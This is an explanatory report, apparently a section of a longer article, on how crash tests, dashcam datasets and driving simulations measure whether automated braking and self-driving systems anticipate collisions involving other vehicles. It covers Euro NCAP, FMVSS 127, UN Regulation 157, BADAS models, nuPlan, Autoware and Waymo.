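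A crash would leave the ego vehicle far less room to stop. If the target hit something and slid to a halt in 26 metres, like the wreck in the three-car example, the ego vehicle would have 57 metres but need 58, even if it braked at the moment of impact. A car can therefore pass the braking test at every speed and still be unable to avoid a lead vehicle that crashes.

Euro NCAP keeps other vehicles at least 5 metres from the test vehicle's path unless the scenario requires them. It also bans overhead signs and bridges from the test area, and manhole covers and reflective studs close to the path. These rules make results easier to repeat but remove the objects that older radar was prone to mistake for obstacles. A system that braked too readily on the road would not score worse for it in these tests.

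The protocol does allow for one way of reducing false activations. Some cars monitor the driver and adjust the sensitivity of the warning or braking to the driver's state, and manufacturers can have certain scenarios tested with this feature switched on. If the driver is looking at a phone, an early intervention is less likely to interrupt a deliberate swerve.

A few AEB scenarios include extra vehicles. In the standard version of the crossing test, three parked vehicles hide a car about to cross the ego vehicle's path. In one head-on test, two cars approach in the opposite lane, and the rear one pulls out to overtake. At 50 km/h, the overtaking car starts about 14 metres behind the other and finishes its lane change 1.5 seconds before it would hit the ego vehicle. Forecasting the overtaking car's path may help the ego vehicle, but the two oncoming cars travel at the same speed, so there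 is no collision between them to forecast.

### Cruise control and stationary cars

Euro NCAP tests adaptive cruise control separately, under the same protocol that rewards hazard messages. It sets the cruise control to its closest following distance and counts only braking of up to 5 m/s², with a tolerance of 10%. At each test speed, the car earns full marks if cruise control alone avoids the collision. It earns half marks if cruise control cuts the impact speed by more than 15 km/h before automatic emergency braking (AEB) activates. If cruise control does less than that, the car earns nothing, even if AEB then prevents the collision.

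The tests with a stationary car run from 60 to 130 km/h, on a straight road and on a bend. Braking at 5 m/s² from 130 km/h takes about 130 metres, so the system must recognize the stationary car as an obstacle at least 3.6 seconds before it would hit it. Betschinske and Peters' emergency algorithm does not brake until 1.6 seconds before. Cruise control that ignores anything it has never detected moving, as the Ram and Jeep manual describes, would score no points in these tests.

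In another test, a car moves into the ego vehicle's lane from the next one. In the slower version, the ego vehicle travels at 50 km/h and the other car at 10 km/h, timed so that they would touch just as the other car finished its lane change. The test seems to require prediction, since a system that waited for the lane change to finish would react too late.

The car can pass the test without forecasting the lane change, though forecasting it would make the braking gentler. The lane change takes about five seconds, and the two cars' paths begin to overlap roughly halfway through, about 2.6 seconds before contact. Braking at 5 m/s² has to start 1.1 seconds before contact. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the system has about a second to decide after the other car begins to enter its path.

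### The American standard and its delay

The US rule that carmakers contested in 2024 is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127. According to eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, it aims to reduce deaths and injuries in crashes where drivers don't brake or don't brake hard enough. It covers cars and light trucks up to 4,536 kg. *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, from the test equipment supplier 4activeSystems, lists three tests with a lead vehicle that is stopped, moving slowly or decelerating. Euro NCAP's AEB tests use the same three situations, none of which includes a second lead vehicle.

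Euro NCAP and the US standard differ mainly in how strict they are. Euro NCAP awards points, and a carmaker can still sell a car that scores badly. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an article by the law firm Nelson Mullins, explains that the US standard requires a car to avoid hitting the lead vehicle at all. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

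On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for its automatic emergency braking mandate from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers would have one year more. Although NHTSA's description of the change is titled *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the extension is still a proposal, and the public has 60 days from its formal publication to comment.

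NHTSA's reason is that, in preliminary tests, the systems in 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The agency also asked for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking, which carmakers had raised in their original objection.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer, medical and police groups and insurers, replied the same day. The group's president, Chase (2026), called the delay unnecessary and dangerous in *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*. Chase pointed out that the industry already had more than five years to comply and that 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. Chase also found it odd that the government was delaying the rule while speeding up the introduction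 of self-driving cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

The 90% figure is weaker support than it looks, because it counts all cars that have AEB, whether or not they would pass. Only just over half of the 2024 models passed the insurers' tests at 70 km/h, and the US standard goes up to 100 km/h. But that pass rate was a large improvement on the year before, which doesn't fit well with Morrison's remark about slow progress. NHTSA's announcement gives no failure rates, so it is hard to judge whether carmakers need two more years. Either way, the deadline concerns how well cars brake for one vehicle ahead.

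### When the lead vehicle steers away

The cut-out test recreates the Culver City crash on a track. The ego vehicle follows a real car that hides a stationary dummy car in the lane ahead. In Euro NCAP's version, the lead car travels at 50 or 70 km/h and begins to change lanes, without indicating, when it is 3.0 seconds from the dummy. That is about 42 metres at the lower speed and 58 metres at the higher one. The lane change is 44 metres long at the lower speed and 60 metres at the higher, so the lead car finishes moving over only as it passes the dummy.

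In Euro NCAP's test, the ego vehicle travels at 70 or 90 km/h, with its cruise control set to that speed, and the lead vehicle travels 20 km/h slower. Normally, the cruise control would have slowed the car to the lead vehicle's speed before the lane change. The car may then accelerate as soon as the lane seems clear, as the Tesla did in Culver City.

The following table estimates how much time the system has. It assumes a lead vehicle 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, a following gap of one second, braking at 5 m/s² and half a second for the brakes to respond. Times count from the start of the lane change.

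| | Both cars at 50 km/h | Both cars at 70 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle's distance from the dummy at the start | 60 m | 82 m |
| Distance the ego vehicle needs to stop, once braking | 19 m | 38 m |
| Camera can see about half of the dummy | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
| Latest time to decide to brake | 2.4 s | 1.8 s |

One of two ways a car can pass this test is to sense the dummy before the lead vehicle moves out of the way, for example with radar that passes under that vehicle. With the rough range of 75 metres estimated earlier, the radar could detect the dummy one second before the lane change starts if the car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 0.4 seconds after it starts at 70 km/h. The car would also have to treat a stationary echo from under another vehicle as an obstacle, which makes false activations more likely.

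The car can also pass by waiting until the dummy comes into view and then braking promptly. By these estimates, a camera-only car has 1.3 seconds to recognise the dummy and decide at 50 km/h, and 0.7 seconds at 70 km/h. This is tight at the higher speed but possible, so a pass doesn't show that the car detected the dummy while it was hidden. If the car were still 20 km/h faster than the lead vehicle when the lane change began, these times would fall to 0.6 and 0.3 seconds, and the car would have to decide before its camera could see much of the dummy.

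Test laboratories already collect the data needed to distinguish prediction from reaction. Euro NCAP defines the start of braking by cruise control as the moment when deceleration first reached 0.2 m/s², traced back from the point where it passes 1.5 m/s². The lead vehicle holds its speed, so braking that began before it started to move aside would be good evidence that the test car had sensed the dummy. But the score depends on how much speed the car loses before impact, not on when it began to brake. Publishing the braking times would show whether the car braked before the lead vehicle moved aside.

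The cut-out test also carries little weight. It is worth 1 of the 40 points for driver assistance, and a version with a stationary motorcycle is worth another half point. A car can earn twice as many points by exchanging hazard messages. However, laboratories run the cut-out test at every listed speed, while in the tests with stationary and slower targets they generally check only a few speeds against the manufacturer's predicted results.

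Predicting a crash between the other two vehicles would not help either. When the lead vehicle starts its lane change at 50 km/h, its driver could still stop in time by braking at 2.3 m/s². At 70 km/h, 3.2 m/s² would be enough. The lead vehicle steers clear of the dummy in every run, so a system that predicted a collision would be wrong every time, even if it then passed the test by braking for the dummy.

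Euro NCAP also publishes a separate grade for systems that combine cruise control with steering on motorways and main roads. Its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) caps the points for assistance at the points for keeping the driver engaged, so the grade might not change if a carmaker improved its system's handling of hidden cars but did nothing to keep the driver attentive. The engagement score also covers marketing. A carmaker loses 5 of the 100 points if its marketing implies more assistance than the system provides, which could apply if it advertised a system's response to several vehicles as an ability to foresee crashes.

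### The UN rule for automated lane keeping

UN Regulation 157 applies to systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway without the driver having to watch the road. It also requires a cut-out test, in which the car must avoid a stationary vehicle or other obstacle that comes into view after the vehicle ahead swerves around it. A system must pass this test to be approved, rather than earning points for it.

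The car must also avoid hitting a lead vehicle that brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in too closely. Like the RSS formula, this requirement doesn't cover a lead vehicle that stops faster than its brakes allow because it hits something.

At low speed, the regulation requires a following distance long enough for a car to stop without predicting what will happen ahead. The original version, adopted in 2020, allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h and required a gap of 1.6 seconds at that speed, or about 27 metres. With a half-second delay and braking of 8 m/s², a car needs just under 26 metres to stop from 60 km/h, so it could stop in time even if the lead vehicle came to a halt instantly.

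A later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. At that speed the same car needs almost 100 metres, a gap of 2.8 seconds. Few drivers leave that much room, and if a system did, other cars would move into the space. Information about the second lead vehicle is therefore much more useful at motorway speeds.

### Tests outside the official programmes

In July 2025 the Chinese car website Dongchedi tested the driver assistance systems of 36 cars in six dangerous situations on a highway. The cars passed 44 of 183 runs, or 24%. In one situation, the lead car swerved away from an obstacle, as in Euro NCAP's cut-out test.

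Each car attempted each situation at most once, so a car that would avoid the obstacle half the time was equally likely to be recorded as a success or a failure. In Cellina and colleagues' track tests of two cars, the same systems sometimes stopped and sometimes failed under nearly the same conditions. The overall pass rate is more reliable because it is based on 183 runs, but it applies to six situations that the testers chose for their difficulty. Testing 36 cars in six situations should have produced 216 runs, so 33 are missing. Comparing two cars by their number of passes could be misleading if they did not face the same situations.

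The cars also followed the lead vehicle closely. In the estimates for Euro NCAP's test, shortening the following gap by half a second gives the system half a second less to decide. At 70 km/h, a gap of half a second would bring the deadline forward to 1.3 seconds, only 0.2 seconds after the dummy is half visible. Close following also makes it harder for radar to pass under the lead vehicle. The results may therefore be worse than they would be at a normal distance, although some drivers choose the shortest setting.

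AAA, the American motoring organisation, has tested emergency braking at junctions. According to its report *Braking Bad* (2022), two types of junction crash accounted for 39.2% of deaths in a large group of collisions between two passenger vehicles from 2016 to 2020. In these crashes, a car either hits the side of another that is crossing its path or turns left in front of oncoming traffic. The systems AAA tested prevented 17 of 20 collisions with a stationary car at 30 mph (48 km/h), but failed when the other vehicle was crossing or oncoming.

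AAA repeated the junction tests in 2026 with four new models that had emergency braking designed for junctions. Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026) reports that all four avoided a collision in standardised left-turn tests, but three failed when another vehicle turned into their path.

The difference may be that an oncoming car's path is harder to forecast when that car turns. If the ego vehicle turns instead, the oncoming car continues straight, so the system can predict its path correctly by projecting it forward at its current speed. In Euro NCAP's version, the ego vehicle has also switched on its indicator about a second before the turn. When the oncoming car turns, the same projection has it passing safely in its own lane until it begins to steer, which leaves a system that relies on simple projection very little time.

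Four cars are too few to establish how common this weakness is, but the result suggests that passing a standard test doesn't ensure that a car can handle the same crash with the roles reversed. Euro NCAP's list of collisions with other cars includes the tested car turning across an oncoming car's path, but not an oncoming car turning across the tested car's path. Carmakers therefore have less reason to work on the second case.

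### A lead vehicle that crashes

The lead vehicle never crashes into anything in Euro NCAP's 2026 scenarios, the three lead-vehicle tests of the US standard, or the requirements of UN Regulation 157 described above. The only possible collision in each of them involves the ego vehicle. A carmaker therefore gains no points or approval for predicting collisions between other vehicles, and no official result can show whether its cars do so.

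The cut-out test would become a test of collision prediction with a small change, if the lead vehicle hit the stationary dummy instead of changing lanes. Suppose the lead and ego vehicles are travelling at 70 km/h, one second apart, and the dummy has the same mass as the lead vehicle. If the lead vehicle and dummy lock together and slide to a halt at 7 m/s², they travel about 7 metres. An ego vehicle that responds only to the lead vehicle then has 26 metres to stop in. With a half-second delay and braking at 8 m/s², it needs 33 metres, so it hits the wreck at about 39 km/h. If both vehicles start at 50 km/h, the ego vehicle falls short by less than 2 metres and the impact speed is about 19 km/h.

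To stop in time at 70 km/h, the ego vehicle would have to decide to brake about 0.4 seconds before the lead vehicle hit the dummy. A system that predicts the collision could brake in time, because the lead vehicle can no longer avoid the dummy by braking once it is 1.2 seconds away, or by swerving once it is about 0.9 seconds away. A system that detects the hidden dummy without predicting the collision could also brake in time. The modified test would therefore fail systems that react only to the lead vehicle, which pass the present test, but it would not distinguish systems that predict the collision from those that only react to several vehicles. To distinguish them, the test would have to place the other two vehicles in the next lane.

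A test that ends in a crash would also be harder to stage, because a second dummy would have to replace the lead vehicle. The present test uses a real car, and Euro NCAP rules out a robot-controlled platform for it. The dummy's low platform could block the path that radar takes under an ordinary car. Unless the laboratory left part of the hidden car in view, a system that depends on that path might fail on the track but work on the road. Simulation avoids these problems because nothing gets damaged and the tester can decide what each sensor detects.

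## How well do systems anticipate crashes in recorded and simulated traffic?

Researchers use dashcam recordings of thousands of real crashes to measure how well software anticipates a collision. In a simulation, unlike a recording, the car's actions can change what happens next. Few of the scores from either method concern crashes between two other vehicles, and some scores improve when a model raises the alarm too often.

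### Raising an alarm from video

In the dashcam task, a model processes video from a forward-facing camera and continually updates a risk score between 0 and 1. It raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The model has no radar, so it must estimate distances and closing speeds from the video.

*Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (Moura, Zhu and Zvitia, 2025) describes a public collection of 1,500 dashcam videos, each about 40 seconds long, that many recent models use. Nexar's dashcams save a recording when the car brakes hard or accelerates suddenly. Half of the videos show ordinary driving, and the rest show 400 collisions and 350 near-collisions. Near-collisions count as events to predict, so a prediction can be correct even when no crash follows.

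*Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (2026) uses Nexar's data because it tests whether a model can anticipate an accident rather than recognise one. Ten people marked when each danger became recognisable, which was 1.6 seconds before the event on average. The test uses 1,344 clips of about ten seconds. Those that lead to a crash or near-crash stop 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds beforehand, so the model never sees the impact. Recognising an accident is easy to confuse with anticipating it. In *Learning from the Unseen* (2026), a model missed two crashes beforehand, but its accident score rose afterwards, when the vehicles had ended up at odd angles.

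Moura and colleagues made the 1.0- and 1.5-second clips only from events in which the danger was already recognisable by then. The results at 1.5 seconds therefore leave out crashes that developed faster.

### Early alarms and false alarms

*Recall* is the share of crashes that set off an alarm, and *precision* is the share of alarms that a crash follows. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of ordinary clips that set off an alarm. All of these depend on the threshold, so researchers often report *average precision*, which covers every threshold:

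average precision = sum of (increase in recall × precision at that threshold)

*Mean time to accident* is the average time between the first alarm and the crash.

Suppose a model gives four crash clips scores of 0.95, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.40, and four ordinary clips scores of 0.70, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10. As the threshold falls, the model catches the four crashes one by one, with precision of 100%, 100%, 75% and 67%. The mean of these four figures, 85%, is its average precision. The table also gives illustrative warning times, which get longer as the threshold falls because a rising score passes a low threshold sooner.

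| Threshold | Crashes caught | Precision | False alarms | Mean time to accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 of 4 | 100% | 0 of 4 | 0.8 s |
| 0.55 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 1 of 4 | 1.3 s |
| 0.35 | 4 of 4 | 67% | 2 of 4 | 2.0 s |

The lowest threshold gives the longest warning times and catches every crash, but it also raises false alarms in half the ordinary clips. A model that raised the alarm at the start of every clip would have the longest warning time possible.

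Some published models warn early but do little better than guessing at identifying which clips lead to a crash or near-crash. *BADAS* tested two older models, UString and DSTA, on Nexar's test data. Their mean times to accident were 9.1 and 9.8 seconds, but their average precision was only 48% and 53%. Guessing would score about 50%, because half the clips lead to a crash or near-crash. For comparison, ten people with defensive-driving certificates marked when they would have acted in 726 events involving the filming car, and their median was 1.7 seconds before impact.

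Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction*, proposed a stricter way to score warnings. They count an alarm as a warning only if it comes after the danger has appeared, and treat earlier alarms as false. Under this rule, the mean time to accident on the larger of their two datasets can be at most 1.86 seconds, whereas earlier papers had reported more than three. They also average recall only over thresholds that keep the false-alarm rate below a set limit.

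| Time before the crash | No cap | At most 10% false alarms | At most 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1.0 s | 94% | 67% | 34% |
| 1.0–1.5 s | 84% | 40% | 9% |
| 1.5–2.0 s | 72% | 21% | 2% |
| Guessing | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |

These results are for their own model, which did better than the four earlier ones they tested. A car approaching a stationary queue at 30 m/s and braking at 8 m/s² must start braking about 1.9 seconds before it would otherwise hit the queue. That far ahead of a crash, the model caught only about a fifth of the dangers with the false-alarm rate capped at 10%, and a system that brakes by itself would need a far lower rate.

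Even these measures check a model only at selected moments. *Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation* (2026) points out that models with very different risk curves can get nearly the same scores, even when one of them estimates high risk well before anything dangerous appears.

### The BADAS models

Nexar has improved its predictor quickly. BADAS-1.0 dates from October 2025, and *Beyond the Beep* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2026) introduced BADAS-2.0 the following April. *BADAS-3.0* (Goldshmidt, Scott and Niccolini, 2026) followed in November, from three of the same developers, who are now at a company called Empiric Earth. The table gives the three models' results on Nexar's test, averaged over the three warning times.

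| Model | Average precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| BADAS-1.0 | 92.5% | 10.9% |
| BADAS-2.0 | 94.0% | 4.6% |
| BADAS-3.0 | 94.9% | No figure found |

Much of the improvement from the first version to the second came from additional training data. The developers ran BADAS-1.0 on millions of unlabelled drives, had people check the clips it flagged as risky, and kept its confident false alarms as examples of what not to flag. The number of training videos grew from 40,000 to 178,500.

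BADAS-2.0's average precision was still 92% at 1.5 seconds, whereas Zhao and colleagues found a steep decline, but the two tests are very different. At 1.5 seconds, Nexar's test leaves out crashes that develop quickly, and average precision penalizes false alarms only lightly when half the clips are crashes. If BADAS-2.0 raised a false alarm in 4.6% of all ten-second stretches of driving, a driver would hear one every 3.6 minutes. The real rate is probably lower, because Nexar's ordinary clips also come from recordings triggered by hard braking or sudden acceleration.

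A model's average warning time can also be longer because it misses more events. On a separate set of unusual dangers, such as animals and fog, the full BADAS-2.0 model caught 91.3% of events before they happened, with an average warning of 1.31 seconds. The smallest version caught 85.5%, but its average warning was longer, at 1.46 seconds. Goldshmidt and colleagues explain that it missed the events that developed late, which would have lowered its average.

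### Crashes that the filming car only witnesses

To test whether a system can foresee other people's collisions, researchers need footage of crashes that do not involve the filming car. When the BADAS-1.0 developers relabelled the common datasets, they found that the share of such crashes varies widely between them.

| Dataset | Crash clips checked | Filming car not involved |
|---|---|---|
| DAD | 163 | 92% |
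| DoTA | 582 | 44% |
| DADA-2000 | 126 | 40% |
| Nexar | 672 | 0% |

Nexar's figure is zero because its collection is limited to events in which the front of the filming car hits, or nearly hits, a car or truck. A high score on this collection is therefore no evidence that a model can forecast a crash between two vehicles ahead.

DAD, a dataset of dashcam videos, comes closest to measuring whether systems anticipate collisions among several vehicles. *VAGNet* (Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan, 2026) reached an average precision of 78% on it, compared with 48% for a 2017 model and about 35% for guessing. Roughly nine in ten of the crashes in DAD are between other road users, so the model must be detecting signs of many of those crashes.

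It is less clear what those signs are, because the model outputs one risk score for the whole scene and doesn't identify which vehicles will collide. It may be responding to chaotic traffic in general. Its mean time to accident was 4.41 seconds on DAD's five-second clips. That average covers many thresholds, including very low ones at which the alarm sounds almost immediately, so it doesn't show that the model could predict a typical crash more than four seconds ahead.

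Skill at predicting crashes between other vehicles may not carry over to crashes that involve the filming car. UString scored 54% on the original DAD. It scored 6%, against about 4% for guessing, on a version made by BADAS-1.0's developers that kept the ordinary clips but only the crashes involving the filming car. That version had only 13 crashes, so a few clips could change the result considerably.

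Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan left out another popular dataset, CCD, because its crash videos are mostly poor-quality clips from YouTube, while its videos of ordinary driving come from a high-quality collection. Many models score above 99% on CCD, probably because they can tell a crash video by its picture quality.

### From an alarm to a manoeuvre

An alarm helps a self-driving car only if the car then takes the right action. BADAS-3.0 also produces six possible paths for the next 6.4 seconds and chooses one. Its developers tested the chosen paths on videos of 100 real collisions and near-misses, stopping each video at the last point when the driver could still have avoided the collision. They checked each chosen path against the recorded movements of the other road users.

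For 89 of the incidents, the test also included an earlier part of the same video, before the hazard was visible. To pass, a system had to avoid the collision in the later part without braking hard or swerving in the earlier one.

| System | Pairs passed | Braked hard or swerved with no hazard visible |
|---|---|---|
| Always brakes at 6 m/s² | 7% | 93% |
| Alpamayo-R1, the best of the other planners | 18% | 10% |
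| BADAS-3.0 | 39% | 13% |
| The recorded driver | 45% | 0% |

A rule that always brakes avoided 98 of the 100 collisions without using any information about the road. A count of avoided collisions therefore can't show whether a system anticipates them unless the test also includes scenes where the vehicle should keep going.

BADAS-3.0 did better partly because it no longer imitated human drivers when choosing its final path. It passed 20% of the pairs when it chose the path most like a human driver's, and 39% when it used an added component trained to prefer paths that avoid a collision. It chose from the same six paths both times, so in many scenes the model had produced a safe path but picked another when imitating drivers.

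### Simulations in which the car's actions count

The test above is *open-loop*, meaning the system makes one plan and nothing in the scene responds to it. In closed-loop simulation, the simulator carries out the first part of the plan and updates the scene, then the system makes a new plan, and this cycle repeats many times. A small steering error can then grow, and a car that brakes early reaches each later part of the scene later than it otherwise would.

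Even in closed-loop simulation, other vehicles don't always respond to the tested car, because some simulators replay their recorded movements. *AETHER* (2026) measured the effect by running four planners through the same scenes with replayed traffic and traffic that could react. Across 656 pairs of runs, collisions that were not the tested car's fault fell by 0.28 per run when the traffic could react. Of the 200 such collisions with replayed vehicles, 98% were rear-end crashes. The tested car had braked harder than 4 m/s² in the previous two seconds in only 6%, so sudden braking was not the usual cause. A replayed car keeps to its recorded speed, so it can run into a tested car that drives more slowly than the car that made the recording. A system that slowed down early because it expected a crash ahead would therefore do worse in this kind of simulation.

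The best-known closed-loop result comes from nuPlan, a benchmark built on recorded city driving. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) found that the simplest rule it tested, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), did better than the best learned planner, a neural network trained on many hours of human driving. IDM uses the same braking formula as Treiber and colleagues' model of drivers who watch several cars, but applies it only to the car ahead.

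The finding holds for closed-loop driving, but learned planners were much better at matching the human driver's path, which nuPlan also measured. The team's improved rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, scored 42 out of 100 on that measure. To win the 2023 nuPlan challenge, the team added a learned component. The combined planner scored 93 in both closed-loop tests, 83 for matching the human path and 90 overall, ahead of 24 other teams. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) explains that the learned component corrected only the distant points of the path, which limited its influence on the driving.

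PDM-Closed won with a crude forecast that assumed other road users would keep moving at constant velocity. It tested several speeds and positions in the lane against this forecast and chose the option with the best result.

Learned planners have since caught up with rule-based ones, so the 2023 result is out of date as a ranking. *PLUTO* (Cheng, Chen and Chen, 2024) reported the first learned planner to beat the best rule-based planner on nuPlan, although it also used hand-written rules to check its candidate paths. *CarPlanner* (2025) then did the same with reinforcement learning, in which a planner improves by trial and error.

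It also provides little evidence on whether forecasting others' collisions would help, because nuPlan hardly tests this. In the version with reactive traffic, IDM controls the other vehicles too, and they brake for whatever is in front of them. That version has no inattentive drivers, so a planner gains nothing from forecasting that one will hit the next car.

### Autoware behind a lead vehicle

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, open-source self-driving software, in a simulated copy of the University of Michigan's test track. This much broader assessment covered 14 skills in 783 test cases, each run three times. Autoware passed a skill only if it never crashed in that skill's tests, and it passed six of the 14.

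In one of the six scenarios, Autoware followed a vehicle that pulled away from rest, held a steady speed and then braked to a stop at between 0.3 and 7.0 m/s². In 120 runs, Autoware never hit the vehicle and always stopped at least 7.4 metres behind it.

Autoware achieved this by keeping very far back. At a steady speed it stayed at least 5.5 seconds behind the lead vehicle, whereas Liu and colleagues consider 0.9 to 2.2 seconds normal. It drove no faster than about 8.3 m/s (30 km/h). At that speed, a car that responds after half a second and then brakes at a moderate 4 m/s² stops within the distance it would otherwise cover in 1.5 seconds. Autoware had more than three times as much room, so it could have avoided hitting the lead vehicle even if that vehicle had stopped instantly.

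The task left out almost all the conditions that would make a forecast useful. It had only one lead vehicle, which never crashed, and speeds were low. The simulator also gave Autoware the exact positions and speeds of other road users, so no vehicle was hidden from it and there were no sensor errors.

In another task, a car in the next lane cut in, and Autoware was braking within 0.1 seconds of the first sideways movement in all 108 runs, well before the car could have entered its lane. On a roundabout, however, it did not respond to vehicles that were about to merge until they were in its path, and it crashed in 46% of those runs. It made the opposite mistake at a junction, where it stopped for a car that it predicted would cross its path, because its prediction software did not take into account that the car was facing a red light.

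Liu and colleagues also ran about 3,500 laps in simulated traffic with dangerous manoeuvres added, then corrected the result for how rare these are on real roads. They estimated that Autoware would crash once every 332 miles (535 km), about 1,000 times the human rate they used for comparison. Its perfect record behind a single lead vehicle did not predict how it would perform in ordinary city traffic.

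### Waymo's reconstructed crashes

In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. When the software replaced the driver who had started the conflict, it avoided every crash. This mostly required obeying traffic rules, such as stopping at red lights and giving way.

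Replacing the other driver is a harder test, because someone else creates the danger. Even a perfect driver cannot avoid every crash in this role, so Waymo built a model driver for comparison. The model driver is unimpaired and never looks away from the conflict, which is better than most people manage. A 2022 follow-up by Scanlon and colleagues, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System Using a Human Driver Behavior Reference Model in Reconstructed Fatal Collisions*, reports the results.

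| | Crashes prevented | Reduction in serious injury risk |
|---|---|---|
| Model of an attentive driver | 62.5% | 84% |
| Waymo's software | 75% | 93% |

The comparison depends on when the model driver's response time starts. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, argue that it should start when events begin to contradict what the driver expected, rather than at a fixed signal such as a brake light, because drivers see brake lights all the time and most need no urgent response. Their model takes longer to respond if the evidence builds up slowly.

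In the three-car example, the outcome could depend on whether the model driver can see the second lead vehicle. If the driver can, the clock could start soon after that vehicle begins to brake hard. If the lead vehicle hides it completely, the driver sees nothing unexpected until the impact 2.7 seconds later. If the software had radar that reaches under the lead vehicle and the model driver had only a normal view, the comparison would partly measure the radar.

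Waymo's results show that its software did better than a demanding human standard in these crashes, but not how it did so. The software may have recognised the danger sooner, braked harder, or already been driving more slowly when the conflict began. Only the first would involve better prediction, and even then the software may have predicted only the other vehicle's path towards Waymo's own car.

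### Why a low crash rate doesn't reveal a forecast

The evidence from real roads is much larger in scale but has the same limitation. Fortune (November 2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, reported Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. The analysis found that Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is strong evidence that the cars drive more safely, but the reduction could come from caution rather than forecasting.

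The three-car example shows how easily a longer following gap can substitute for prediction. The car with the lead-only system would have stopped behind the wreck if its gap had been just over 1.5 seconds instead of 1.1. In a crash record, it would then look the same as a car that followed more closely but predicted the collision.

A self-driving car also has advantages unrelated to other people's collisions. Alcohol, tiredness and phones don't impair its driving, and it can keep to the speed limit on every trip.

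Crashes that start with a collision between two other vehicles are also likely to be a small part of the total. If they made up 2% of the injury crashes that human drivers are in, a system that foresaw and avoided all of them would have only 2% fewer injury crashes as a result. A system that foresaw none of them could still have 82% fewer injury crashes if it avoided enough of the others.
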